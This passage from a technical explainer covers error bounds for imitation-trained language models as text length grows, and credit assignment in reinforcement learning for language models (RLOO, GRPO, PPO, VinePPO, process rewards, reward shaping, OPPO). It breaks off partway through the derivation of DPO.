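LeCun's formula keeps the error rate fixed as the text gets longer. Foster and colleagues show that training on longer texts can lower the rate just enough to compensate.

Their argument starts from the sequence-level formulation. Because the log-loss of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-losses, next-token training is also maximum likelihood estimation over whole responses. Statisticians have long known how close such an estimate comes to the true distribution, and their bounds don't depend on how many parts each outcome has. They measure closeness by the *Hellinger distance* $D$, defined by

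$$D^2(P,Q) = \sum_y \big(\sqrt{P(y)}-\sqrt{Q(y)}\big)^2$$

For the four greetings, the partly trained model has probabilities 0.72, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.08, and the reference model has 0.25 each. The squared distance is 0.239, so the distance $D$ is 0.489. Rohatgi and colleagues state that, for any score between 0 and 1, the two models' average scores differ by at most $D$. The reader's average reward is 0.72 under the partly trained model and 0.25 under the reference model, a difference of 0.47, which is just below this limit.

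Now suppose that a developer chooses among a finite class $\Pi$ of candidate models by log-loss on $n$ texts, and that the class is *realizable*, meaning that one of the candidates matches the writers' distribution exactly. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D^2(\hat\pi,\pi_E) \le \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the chosen model and $\pi_E$ the writers' policy. With a million candidates, 10,000 texts and 99% confidence, the right side is 2 × ln(10⁸)/10,000 = 0.0037. Its square root is 0.061, so the chosen model's average score is at most about 0.06 below the writers', whether the texts have 10 tokens or 10,000.

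Length drops out of the guarantee because a longer text also provides more evidence about the parameters. If a clone fails on 6% of texts, its error rate is about 0.06% per token for 100-token texts and 0.006% for 1,000-token texts, and LeCun's formula gives a 94% chance of success in both cases. But the guarantee covers only texts like those in training, so a model trained on 100-token letters may still perform badly when a user asks for 1,000 tokens.

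The same average error per token can be spread over texts in different ways. Suppose a model makes an error on 1% of tokens in 100-token texts. Then 99% of texts are error-free if one text in a hundred is wrong from start to finish, 37% are if errors are independent, and none are if every text contains exactly one error. The older analysis bounds the average error per token, so it has to allow for the worst spread, which adds the extra factor of length.

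Foster and colleagues instead bound the probability that a text contains any disagreement. If the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, this probability is the same whether the texts come from the expert or the clone, because both write identical prefixes up to the first disagreement. The clone may do anything after that, but when each text receives a single score, this can lower the score by at most 1. The expected loss is therefore at most the probability of a disagreement.

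The bound above also covers human writers, who vary their choices, though the argument for them is more involved. For them, the loss in quality shrinks only with the square root of the number of texts, so halving it takes four times as many. If there are rewards at every step that can add up to $H$, the number of texts needed grows in proportion to $H$ for a writer who never varies, and to $H^2$ in the worst case for one who does.

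Two conditions limit how far this result applies to actual language models. First, the candidates have to share parameters across positions, as transformers do. If a developer picked a separate model for each of 100 positions from a million candidates each, the class would contain $10^{600}$ combinations, and the 0.06 would become 0.53. Second, the class has to be small compared with the data. A network with a billion 8-bit parameters has about $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, and guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 with this formula would take more than a trillion texts. We can therefore learn about the effect of length from this result, but very little about how good a particular network will be.

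Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training neural networks to copy expert networks in Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged figure has to walk, and in the Atari game BeamRider, where the player shoots at enemies. They recorded episodes of 50 to 500 steps from each expert, then trained a network of the same design from scratch with log-loss. They rescaled the rewards so that longer episodes weren't worth more. For a given number of episodes, the gap between the copy's reward and the expert's was about the same at all lengths in Walker2d and shrank with length in BeamRider, perhaps because longer episodes contain more data.

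In their language experiment, a small transformer learned to complete strings of three kinds of brackets so that every bracket closes in the right order, and a second transformer of the same design learned from its output. Here, by contrast, the clone's shortfall grew with the number of symbols it had to write, although the paper's introduction describes the language results as largely independent of length. Foster and colleagues attribute the growth to the task, since longer strings require a more complex expert, and the bound allows for a larger class. As evidence, they show that the size of the expert's weights, a rough proxy for complexity, also grows with length. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory less reassuring for writing, because longer texts usually also have more to keep track of. In all of these experiments, the clone had the same design as its expert, so the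 class was guaranteed to contain the expert.

### When no candidate is right

Nobody can give a network the same design as the people who wrote the web, and, as the prime factors example showed, no practical network can match their cloned policy exactly. Statisticians call a class of models *misspecified* when no model in it matches the true distribution. Rohatgi and colleagues give another example, a small model that learns to copy a larger one.

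An invented example shows how misspecification makes length matter again. Suppose all writers open their letters with "Dear", and one letter in 1,000 then continues in Latin. The model class contains two models. Model A always writes "Dear", but its probability for each token of a Latin letter is too low by a factor of 2.718, which adds 1 to the log-loss for each of those tokens. Model B gives Latin tokens the right probabilities, but it opens half of its letters with "Hey", which adds 0.693 to the log-loss of every letter.

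| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of letters affected | at most 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Extra log-loss, 100-token letters | 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 | 0.693 |
| Extra log-loss, 1,000-token letters | 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 | 0.693 |

Training picks model A, which is nearly perfect, when letters are 100 tokens long, but it picks model B when they are 1,000 tokens long, even with more data. A reader counts each letter as wrong at most once, whereas the log-loss of a rare letter grows with every token.

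Rohatgi and colleagues measure this effect by comparing the model that training picks with the best one in the class:

$$D^2(\hat\pi,\pi_E) \;\lesssim\; C \cdot \min_{\pi\in\Pi} D^2(\pi,\pi_E) + \text{an error that vanishes with more data}$$

$C$ matters only under misspecification, because otherwise the minimum is zero. They prove that, under misspecification, $C$ for log-loss can grow in proportion to the length of the text. If the best model in the class has a squared distance of 0.0001 from the writers, it loses at most 0.01 in quality. At 1,000 tokens, log-loss may pick a model with a squared distance on the order of 0.1, which could lose about 0.3.

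The upper limit on $C$ also depends on how much a model can underestimate a token's probability. If models can assign zero probability to a token that writers use, log-loss can fail completely. When the expert is a model whose probabilities the developer can read, mixing a small amount of the expert's probabilities into the learner's removes this dependence but not the growth with length.

Foster and colleagues show that, even under misspecification, the error bound does not depend on length if some candidate model is close to the truth in $\chi^2$-divergence, a stricter measure. This divergence becomes very large when a model gives almost no probability to something writers do, so model A does not meet this condition.

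### Losses that don't split into tokens

Log-loss splits into a sum over tokens, but other losses on whole responses don't, and one of them avoids the growth with length. The *ρ-estimator*, which Rohatgi and colleagues take from the statistics literature, compares two candidates by the ratio $x$ of the probabilities they give to a complete text and scores it by

$$\tau(x) = \frac{\sqrt{1/x}-1}{\sqrt{1/x}+1}$$

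This lies between −1 and 1, so a single text can't dominate the comparison, however long it is. The estimator then picks the candidate whose worst score against any other candidate is lowest.

In the example, model A gives an ordinary letter twice the probability that model B does, which scores −0.17. Model A gives a Latin letter a far lower probability than model B does, which scores almost 1. The average over all letters is about −0.17 in favor of model A, for both 100 and 1,000 tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the estimator keeps $C$ constant in general. But it has to compare each candidate against every possible rival, and each comparison involves a product over all the tokens of a text, so it cannot be run at the scale of language model training.

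They also prove that no token-by-token loss can avoid this growth in error in the worst case. The theorem covers any method that fixes its predictions one position at a time, even if it knows the writers' exact probabilities up to that point. But their proof uses a class without shared parameters, whose best member has a squared distance of only $2^{-H}$ from the truth. At 100 tokens, this squared distance is negligible even when multiplied by 100. They acknowledge this weakness and leave finding a stronger construction as an open problem.

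Rohatgi and colleagues study whether an efficient algorithm can do nearly as well as the ρ-estimator. They use *autoregressive linear models*, which compute each token's score as a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, much like the last layer of a language model with everything below it frozen. Log-loss training is efficient for this class. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, they prove that no efficient algorithm can bring $C$ down to a constant, or even to a power of $\log H$. A factor like $\sqrt{H}$, about 32 instead of 1,000 for a 1,000-token text, remains possible. The proof doesn't apply if the learner has access to the true model's probabilities.

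Between these extremes, more computation can improve accuracy. Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm cuts the text into chunks of $K$ tokens and uses a version of the ρ-estimator to fit each chunk as a unit, given everything before it. This reduces the factor from about $H$ to $H/K$, which would be 100 for a 1,000-token text in chunks of 10 tokens. The computation grows exponentially with chunk size, but in theory it stays manageable as long as $K$ is a small constant. They prove this only for a vocabulary of two tokens, and the algorithm is a long way from being practical for language models, which have vocabularies of tens of thousands.

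### Asking the expert for corrections

Another remedy from robotics is to show the clone what to do after its own mistakes. The best-known method is DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. The clone drives, the expert records what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the developer adds these records to the training data and retrains the clone. After a few rounds, the data include examples of how to steer away from the edge of the road.

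How much DAgger helps depends on how recoverable mistakes are. Foster and colleagues describe a quantity $\mu$, the most reward that a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterward. For the cloned driver, $\mu$ may be small, because an expert can steer back. For the letter to Anna, $\mu$ is 1, the entire reward, because nothing the expert writes after "Hey" can turn it into "Dear". DAgger's loss bound is proportional to $\mu H$, so it improves on the older quadratic bound only where mistakes can be repaired.

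The procedure, like the similar proposal by Ortega and colleagues, needs an expert at every step, which is rarely possible for text. The person who wrote a web page isn't available, and a substitute might not know who the text was for. One round on 10,000 drafts of 500 tokens each would also require five million next-token decisions, and each would show only one of the continuations a writer might have chosen. Corrections are much easier to get when the expert is a program, such as a large model that a smaller one is learning to copy, because it can supply its probabilities for any prefix.

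Live access to the expert may also be less valuable than roboticists assumed. Foster and colleagues prove that, for realizable classes with shared parameters, no interactive method can improve on plain log-loss cloning in the worst case, though they still expect interaction to help in particular problems. In one of their constructed examples, the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but its second action, which can repair a bad first one, is simple. An interactive learner can ignore the complicated pattern and learn the repair, while a learner with only recordings has to imitate the pattern. Under misspecification, the barrier for token-by-token methods also applies to some interactive algorithms, and Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether others can overcome it.

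Reinforcement learning also trains a model on prefixes it wrote itself, and it needs only a score for the finished text. A score is much easier to obtain than a correction at every token, but a low score doesn't show where the text went wrong.

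## How does each token get its share of the credit for a response?

Suppose the reference model opens the letter to Anna with "Dear Bob", and the reader gives it a reward of 0. Only the name was wrong, but reinforcement learning has just that one number for adjusting the probability of each word. Working out which actions earned or lost a reward that arrives at the end is the problem of *credit assignment*, and the two formulations solve it differently.

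### One reward, two answers

In the sequence-level formulation, the whole response is a single action, so the learner compares the response's reward with the average reward for the prompt. Under the reference model the average is 0.25, and the reward for "Dear Bob" is 0.25 below it. The update gives every token this difference as its weight, so "Dear" and "Bob" both get −0.25. Researchers call this *broadcasting*.

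In the token-level formulation, a token's weight is its *advantage*, which is how much better it does than the policy's average from the same prefix. Appending a given token to a prefix always produces the same new prefix, so the advantage is the value of the prefix after the token minus the value before it. Under the reference model, the values are 0.25 for the prompt, 0.5 after "Dear" and 0 after "Hey". In "Dear Bob", the greeting therefore gets 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25 and the name gets 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

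| Greeting | Broadcast weight, both words | Advantage of first word | Advantage of second word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dear Anna | +0.75 | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| Dear Bob | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.5 |
| Hey Anna | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Hey Bob | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

In every row, the two advantages add up to the broadcast weight. *OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that the advantages in a response sum to its reward minus the value of the prompt, because each value in between is added once and subtracted once. The token-level learner splits this amount among the tokens, while the sequence-level learner gives all of it to each token.

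As with the REINFORCE weights earlier, the average update is the same either way. The broadcast weight of "Dear" averages (0.75 − 0.25)/2 = +0.25, which is its advantage. The weights of the names after "Dear" do differ, but both by the same 0.25. Such a shift has no effect on the average update, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens always add up to 1. If $b$ is a number that doesn't depend on the token,

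$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[b\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\big] = b\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

A number that one can subtract from the reward for this reason is a *baseline*. The 0.25 in the broadcast weights is one.

Exact advantages and broadcasting differ in how noisy their gradient estimates are. For the single parameter used earlier, with a derivative of 0.5 for "Dear" and −0.5 for "Hey", exact advantages produce the true gradient of 0.125 in every sample. With broadcasting, a sample produces 0.375 for "Dear Anna", −0.125 for "Dear Bob" and 0.125 for the other two. The average is still 0.125, but the standard deviation is 0.177, which is larger than the gradient. Averaging over 100 samples reduces the standard deviation to 0.018.

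Exact advantages require exact values, which nobody has for real text. The main algorithms differ in whether and how they estimate advantages.

### A baseline from other responses

The cheapest baseline comes from sampling several responses to the same prompt. *REINFORCE leave-one-out* (RLOO) subtracts from each response's reward the average reward of the others. For $k$ responses the weight of response $i$ is

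$$R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j$$

If each of the four greetings is sampled once, "Dear Anna" gets 1 − 0 = 1 and each of the others gets 0 − 1/3 ≈ −0.33. The baseline for a response doesn't depend on that response, so the average update stays correct.

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, subtracts the average of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

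$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The same four samples have an average reward of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives "Dear Anna" a score of 1.73 and the others −0.58. Every token in a response receives that response's score. The method needs no value network, and it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the MATH competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%.

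Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, point out that GRPO's gradient is biased because each response's baseline includes its own reward. This alone is harmless, since the reward minus the group average always equals $(G-1)/G$ times the RLOO weight for a group of $G$ responses, which only makes every update slightly smaller. Dividing by the standard deviation has a bigger effect. In a group of eight responses with one success, the success gets a weight of 2.65, while in a group of eight with four successes, each success gets a weight of 1. Prompts that the model rarely solves therefore count for more than they would in a plain average.

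### A learned value for every prefix

PPO, the standard algorithm for training from human feedback until about 2024, turns its value network's predictions into weights by *generalized advantage estimation*:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

$\gamma$ is the discount factor, usually 1 for text, and $\delta_t$ is the change in predicted value at one token, plus any reward given there. The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much later changes count towards earlier tokens. At $\lambda = 0$, a token gets only its own change. At $\lambda = 1$, the changes add up to the final reward minus the value of the prefix before the token.

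So PPO doesn't always assign credit as the table above suggests. For "Dear Bob" with exact values, "Dear" gets +0.25 at $\lambda = 0$, but 0.25 − 0.95 × 0.5 = −0.225 at $\lambda = 0.95$ and −0.25 at $\lambda = 1$. When $\lambda$ is at or near 1, PPO penalizes the first word for the second, as broadcasting does.

A high $\lambda$ protects the learner against a bad value network. Suppose the network wrongly predicts 0.1 after "Dear" and 0.2 after "Hey". At $\lambda = 0$, "Dear" gets −0.15 and "Hey" gets −0.05, so the learner keeps moving towards "Hey" however many samples it collects. At $\lambda = 1$, the first word gets the actual reward minus 0.25, which is right on average, and the wrong predictions act only as baselines for the names. Replacing observed rewards with predictions, called *bootstrapping*, reduces noise but lets prediction errors change the direction of the update.

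In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tested whether token-level methods were useful in training from human feedback. When they lowered $\lambda$ in PPO on dialogue data from 1 to 0.95, then 0.5, then 0, the reward fell at each step. They then compared complete methods on Reddit summaries and a dialogue dataset, using models of about 7 billion parameters from the Pythia and Llama families. GPT-4 judged each output against a reference response, and the table shows the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won.

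| Method | Weight of a token | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | estimated advantage | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | reward from that token on, minus the prefix's learned value | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | reward minus a running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, four samples | reward minus the average of the other three | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

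The second and third rows come closest to a direct test, since the vanilla method has a learned baseline for every prefix and REINFORCE doesn't. Their scores differ by at most 3 points, so the prefix baseline didn't justify the extra network it required. Ahmadian and colleagues concluded from this that modeling partial responses is unnecessary when only complete ones receive a reward, and that training from human feedback can be treated as a bandit problem.

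The comparison with PPO is harder to interpret. On the dialogue data, the PPO-trained Llama model wrote only 16.5 tokens on average, compared with 47.2 for REINFORCE and 60.6 for RLOO, so PPO may have done worse partly because that run had settled on very short answers. All of these outputs are also short compared with those of later reasoning models, and the case for token-level credit rests mostly on long outputs.

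Ahmadian and colleagues attribute this result to the model that training starts from. The older studies that found REINFORCE too noisy for language started from random or weak models, whereas a pretrained model has only a few likely tokens at each step, which leaves little variance to reduce. For a choice between two tokens with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the difference in their logits has variance $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 for an even choice and 0.0099 when one token has a probability of 0.99, about 25 times less.

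### Fresh continuations from the middle

Kazemnejad and colleagues drew a different conclusion from the success of simple methods. They suspected that PPO's credit assignment added little because its value network estimated values poorly, and that better estimates would help.

VinePPO replaces the value network with sampling. To estimate the value of a prefix, it samples $K$ continuations and averages their rewards. This works for text because a program can feed a half-finished text back into the model and let it continue, whereas it usually can't return a robot to the middle of a movement. VinePPO doesn't train on these extra continuations. For the letter to Anna, with the default $K = 9$, it would have the model finish "Dear" nine times and take the fraction that continue with "Anna". The estimate averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.167.

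The estimates are correct on average for any number of continuations $K$, but they require generating a lot of extra text. For a solution of ten equal steps, nine continuations from the end of each step except the last add up to about 40 times the length of the solution. To limit this, VinePPO estimates values only at the boundaries between reasoning steps, and all tokens within a step share one advantage.

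Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two models, RhoMath with 1.1 billion parameters and DeepSeekMath with 7 billion, on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. All methods used 64 sampled solutions per training question. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO on both models and both datasets, with a larger lead on the harder MATH problems. VinePPO's training iterations took up to twice as long as PPO's for the larger model and up to five times as long for the smaller, but it reached PPO's best accuracy 1.5 times faster in wall-clock time on the larger model and 3 times faster on the smaller.

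They also checked the value network directly by running 256 continuations from each reasoning step of the 7-billion-parameter model, which gave a nearly exact value to compare with the predictions. PPO's network came within 0.05 of this value in at most 65% of cases, against 70% to 90% for VinePPO. Given five possible next steps from the same point, PPO's network identified the best one hardly more often than chance. Yet the share of variance it explained, the usual measure of a value network's quality, was between 0.7 and 0.9, which is normally considered good. A network can apparently learn which problems the model tends to solve without learning which step in a solution matters, and token-level credit depends on knowing which step matters.

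The network's errors also grew towards the end of a solution, while those of the sampled estimates shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the network had memorized typical openings but that later text was unfamiliar to it. The sampled continuations agree more with each other as less of the solution remains.

### Rewards for steps and words

The methods so far keep the same reward and estimate how it depends on each token. One can also collect more rewards by using a *process reward*, which scores each step of a solution, instead of an *outcome reward*, which scores only the final answer.

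Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared outcome rewards with step-by-step feedback on grade-school mathematics in 2022. Both led to about as many correct final answers, but getting the steps right required feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated it. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps and trained a reward model on them. When they used it to choose the best of many sampled solutions to MATH problems, the chosen solution was correct 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a reward model trained on final answers. They didn't use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment shows that step scores contain useful information but not that they improve reinforcement learning.

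Human judgments of steps are expensive, and later methods label steps automatically. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment in language models, describes how Math-Shepherd labels a step as correct if enough sampled continuations from it reach the right answer. VinePPO does nearly the same calculation, but it samples afresh from the current policy, while Math-Shepherd uses the result to train a separate reward model, whose scores can become outdated as the policy changes.

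Other methods redistribute the score of an existing reward model over the words:

- Successive scores. RED, as *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) describes it, scores every prefix and credits each token with the change. The reward model learned from complete responses, however, so it may score "Dear" alone as a failed greeting and leave all the credit to the name.
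- Attribution. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* hides words from the reward model, measures how the score changes, and converts the results into shares that add up to 1. Each token's reward is its share times the score.
- Revision. Chen, Zhou and colleagues trained a model in 2024 to correct a wrong solution with as few changes as possible, and derived token rewards from its predictions. Such a reviser would replace "Bob" and keep "Dear".
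- Contrast. T-REG, according to Zhang's survey, has the model write both correct and incorrect solutions and credits the tokens whose probabilities differ most between them.

Attribution can't help with a response like "Dear Bob" because the shares are all positive. Every token's reward therefore has the same sign as the total, or is 0 if the total is 0. The measured gains are also uneven. The researchers tried two attribution techniques, one of which was SHAP. On dialogues rated for helpfulness, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model to its starting point 54.0% of the time with SHAP, up from 48.7% without it. On a second dataset, SHAP lowered the rate from 57.6% to 53.8%. A weighted mix of the two techniques did better on both datasets, at 56.3% and 64.8%, but only after a search over 25 short training runs, so the extra tuning may explain some of the gain.

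When several rewards apply to one response, they may depend on different tokens. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) finds the tokens for each reward by running the model over its own response twice, once with the information that the reward's checker uses and once without it. The tokens whose predicted probabilities change most get most of the credit for that reward.

### When a denser signal changes the goal

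Extra rewards can make a worse response score higher than a better one. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and a developer adds 0.01 for every token that looks reasonable. A wrong answer of 200 such tokens then earns 2, while a correct answer of 50 earns 1.5. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that such repeated bonuses favor long episodes, and notes that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which episodes the learner prefers.

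Summing process rewards has the same weakness. A five-step solution with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 totals 3.7, while a flawless three-step solution with 0.9 at each step totals only 2.7. PURE, a 2025 method covered in Zhang's survey, instead values a solution by its worst remaining step, which gives the five-step solution 0.1 and the flawless one 0.9.

There is one way of adding rewards that never changes the best policy. Ng and colleagues proved this in 1999 for *potential-based shaping*, which *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) summarizes. The developer assigns every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and adds to each step the reward

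$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. With $\gamma = 1$, the potential of every intermediate prefix is added once and subtracted once, so the extra rewards for a response sum to the potential of the finished text minus that of the prompt. If all finished texts have a potential of 0, every response to a prompt gains or loses the same amount, and their order stays the same. The best policy under a KL penalty also stays the same, because a constant added to every reward cancels out of its formula.

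In the greetings example, suppose the potential is the true value, which is 0.25 for the prompt, 0.5 after "Dear", and 0 after "Hey" and after every finished greeting. "Dear" then earns +0.25 immediately, "Anna" earns 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, and "Bob" earns −0.5, which are exactly the advantages from the first table. If a developer wrongly sets the potential to 0.9 after "Hey", that word earns +0.65, but the name after it earns −0.9, so the total is still −0.25. The mistake can slow learning, particularly for a learner that gives little weight to later rewards, but it can't make "Hey" the best choice.

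Some methods deliberately break the rule about finished texts. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) divides a long run into segments and rewards each one for bringing the run closer to a recorded example. A failed run keeps the rewards for the progress it made. In the greetings example, this would be like giving "Dear Bob" a reward of 0.5. "Dear Anna" remains the best greeting, but at a KL penalty of $\beta = 1$ the optimal probability of "Dear Bob" rises from 0.175 to 0.259, and that of "Dear Anna" falls from 0.475 to 0.427. This shift may be worth accepting on tasks where the model almost never succeeds and would otherwise learn nothing.

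Sources disagree about whether the guarantee holds when the potential changes during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* states that it does, citing a 2012 proof. *Length Value Model* (2026), which uses predicted response length as the potential, recommends a fixed potential because the standard guarantee doesn't directly cover one trained alongside the policy. For text, the potentials cancel as long as the program adds and subtracts the same number for each prefix. A program can do this by scoring each response with one frozen copy of the potential and updating the copy between batches.

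Potential-based reward shaping does not help a learner that gives every token the same credit, based on the response's total reward. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) shows for GRPO that the intermediate shaping terms cancel in this total, leaving only the potentials of the prompt and the finished text. If the finished text has a potential of 0, only the prompt's potential remains, and the group baseline removes it because it is the same for every response in the group.

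### Does token credit pay off in long responses?

Broadcasting needs no value network or extra continuations, and the credit it assigns is right on average, except for the effect of GRPO's scaling. Kazemnejad and colleagues calculate that a value network for a 7-billion-parameter model takes 112 GB of memory during training. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports that several leading recent systems for reasoning and agent tasks train without a value network.

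Broadcasting gets noisier as responses get longer, and responses have become very long. Zhang's survey gives an average of about 23,000 tokens for DeepSeek-R1 on a 2025 mathematics competition, and about 131,000 tokens over 64 turns for agents in one software engineering setup. Suppose a response consists of 1,000 choices between two equally likely tokens, each choice has its own parameter, and only one choice decides whether the answer is right. With broadcasting, the deciding parameter gets a push of 0.25 in the right direction every time, and each of the other 999 gets a push of 0.25 in a random direction. Together the random pushes are about 32 times as large as the useful one. Averaging over about 1,000 responses reduces them to the same size as the useful push. If the response has only 100 tokens, about 100 responses are enough.

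Li and colleagues write that broadcasting dilutes the signal at the tokens that matter. In this example, the signal is as large as it would be with exact advantages, and the problem is entirely the noise around it. Real text is less noisy than 1,000 coin flips. If the other 999 tokens each had a probability of 0.99, they would add only about as much variance as 40 coin flips.

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) applied the update only to the 20% of tokens where the model's prediction was most uncertain. Accuracy on six benchmarks stayed the same or improved. The learner was a variant of GRPO, so the selected tokens in a response still shared the same advantage. The method picks out the places where the model had a real choice, but some of those choices, such as "so" or "thus", can make no difference to the answer. Dropping the other tokens also removes their part of the true gradient, which subtracting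 a baseline would not do, though that part is probably small.

If noise is the main drawback of broadcasting, larger batches should make up for it. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, on control tasks, short mathematics problems and long tasks in a computer terminal. PPO generally did better with small batches. With larger batches, GRPO often overtook versions of PPO that relied heavily on bootstrapping and matched those that relied on it lightly. GRPO needed larger batches to catch up on longer and more complex tasks. This pattern fits the calculation above and reconciles the 2024 results, since neither method is better at every task length and batch size.

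Value networks may also work better than VinePPO's tests suggested. *Unlocking the Critic* attributes their instability on long reasoning tasks to how developers updated the policy, and reports that they are more stable when each update is small and low in variance. In its experiments, a frozen value network from an earlier PPO run provided the only reward for further training. Once the network's outputs were corrected for length bias and rounded to "right" or "wrong", this training matched ordinary PPO on solutions of up to 5,120 tokens. The network also judged unfinished solutions about as accurately as complete ones. That is easier than choosing the best of five next steps from the same point, as in VinePPO's test, so the two papers' findings can both be true.

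Broadcasting the same credit to every token looks worse in long agent tasks, because much of the text isn't an action. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) found that the commands an agent sends to its environment made up less than 16% of its tokens, so most of a broadcast update goes to the reasoning around them. In the block-pushing game Sokoban, the useful training signal came largely from the commands, and the paper's method gives them more weight. By contrast, *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) assigns credit to whole turns, arguing that token-level signals in conversations of several turns are often noisy and prone to overfitting.

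Li and colleagues report the clearest gains from token credit in long responses. Their method, OPPO, computes how much more likely each token would be if the model had known the right answer, and uses this to update a running estimate of the probability of success. It needs no value network or extra continuations. In the "Dear Bob" example, the estimate starts at 0.25, or odds of 1 to 3. All successful greetings start with "Dear", but only a third of the failed ones do, so "Dear" multiplies the odds by 3 and raises the estimate to 0.5, the true probability of success after that word.

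A program can't measure the failed branch directly, so OPPO uses the model's ordinary probability instead. For "Dear" this is 0.5 rather than 1/3, so the factor is 2 and the new estimate is 0.4. The credit for "Dear" is then +0.15 instead of +0.25, which is too small but has the right sign.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 40,000 mathematics problems. On MATH problems with responses shorter than 257 tokens, OPPO scored 89.2% and GRPO 88.5%. When responses were longer than 1,024 tokens, OPPO scored 62.8% and GRPO 52.0%. OPPO requires a known right answer, so it wouldn't work for writing most letters.

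OPPO also forces every token's weight to have the same sign as the overall result of the response, which partly undoes the benefit of token-level credit. "Dear" in "Dear Bob" gets a negative weight again, and with exact values this halves the average push towards "Dear" in the greetings example, from 0.125 to 0.0625. Without this step, however, accuracy on the AIME competition problems was 43.0%, compared with 46.4% for GRPO and 49.5% for the full method. Li and colleagues explain that tokens in a wrong solution can look promising merely because they resemble the right answer, and the learner then reinforces the faulty reasoning.

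## Do direct preference methods score tokens or whole responses?

A *direct preference method* trains a language model on people's comparisons of responses, without a separate reward model. Each training example has a prompt, a response that a reader preferred and one that the reader rejected. Training adjusts the model's probabilities for these responses to fit the preferences, and doesn't require the model to generate any text.

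The best-known direct preference method is DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Their derivation treats the whole response as one action. A year later, *From $r$ to $Q^*$*, which Rafailov co-wrote, derived the same loss by treating each token as an action and argued that DPO can therefore learn which tokens deserve credit. The second derivation is sound, but whether DPO credits the right tokens depends on the data.

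### The derivation from whole responses

People's comparisons are noisy, so the derivation needs a rule that turns rewards into choices. In the *Bradley-Terry model*, a reader who compares two responses to the same prompt prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

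The reader's choice between two greetings depends only on the difference between their rewards. With a reward of 1 for "Dear Anna" and 0 for the other greetings, the reader picks "Dear Anna" over "Dear Bob" 73.1% of the time, and picks "Dear Bob" over "Hey Anna" 50% of the time.

The usual procedure would fit $r$ to many such comparisons and then search for the best policy. DPO skips the search because the best policy under a KL penalty has a known formula, the reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, divided by the normalizer $Z(x)$. Solving that formula for the reward gives

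$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The normalizer is a sum over all possible responses, which no program could compute for real text. But it depends only on the prompt, and the two responses in a pair share their prompt, so it cancels from the difference. Putting the model in training, $\pi$, in place of $\pi^*$ leaves a loss that a program can compute from four probabilities:

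$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(u), \qquad u = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

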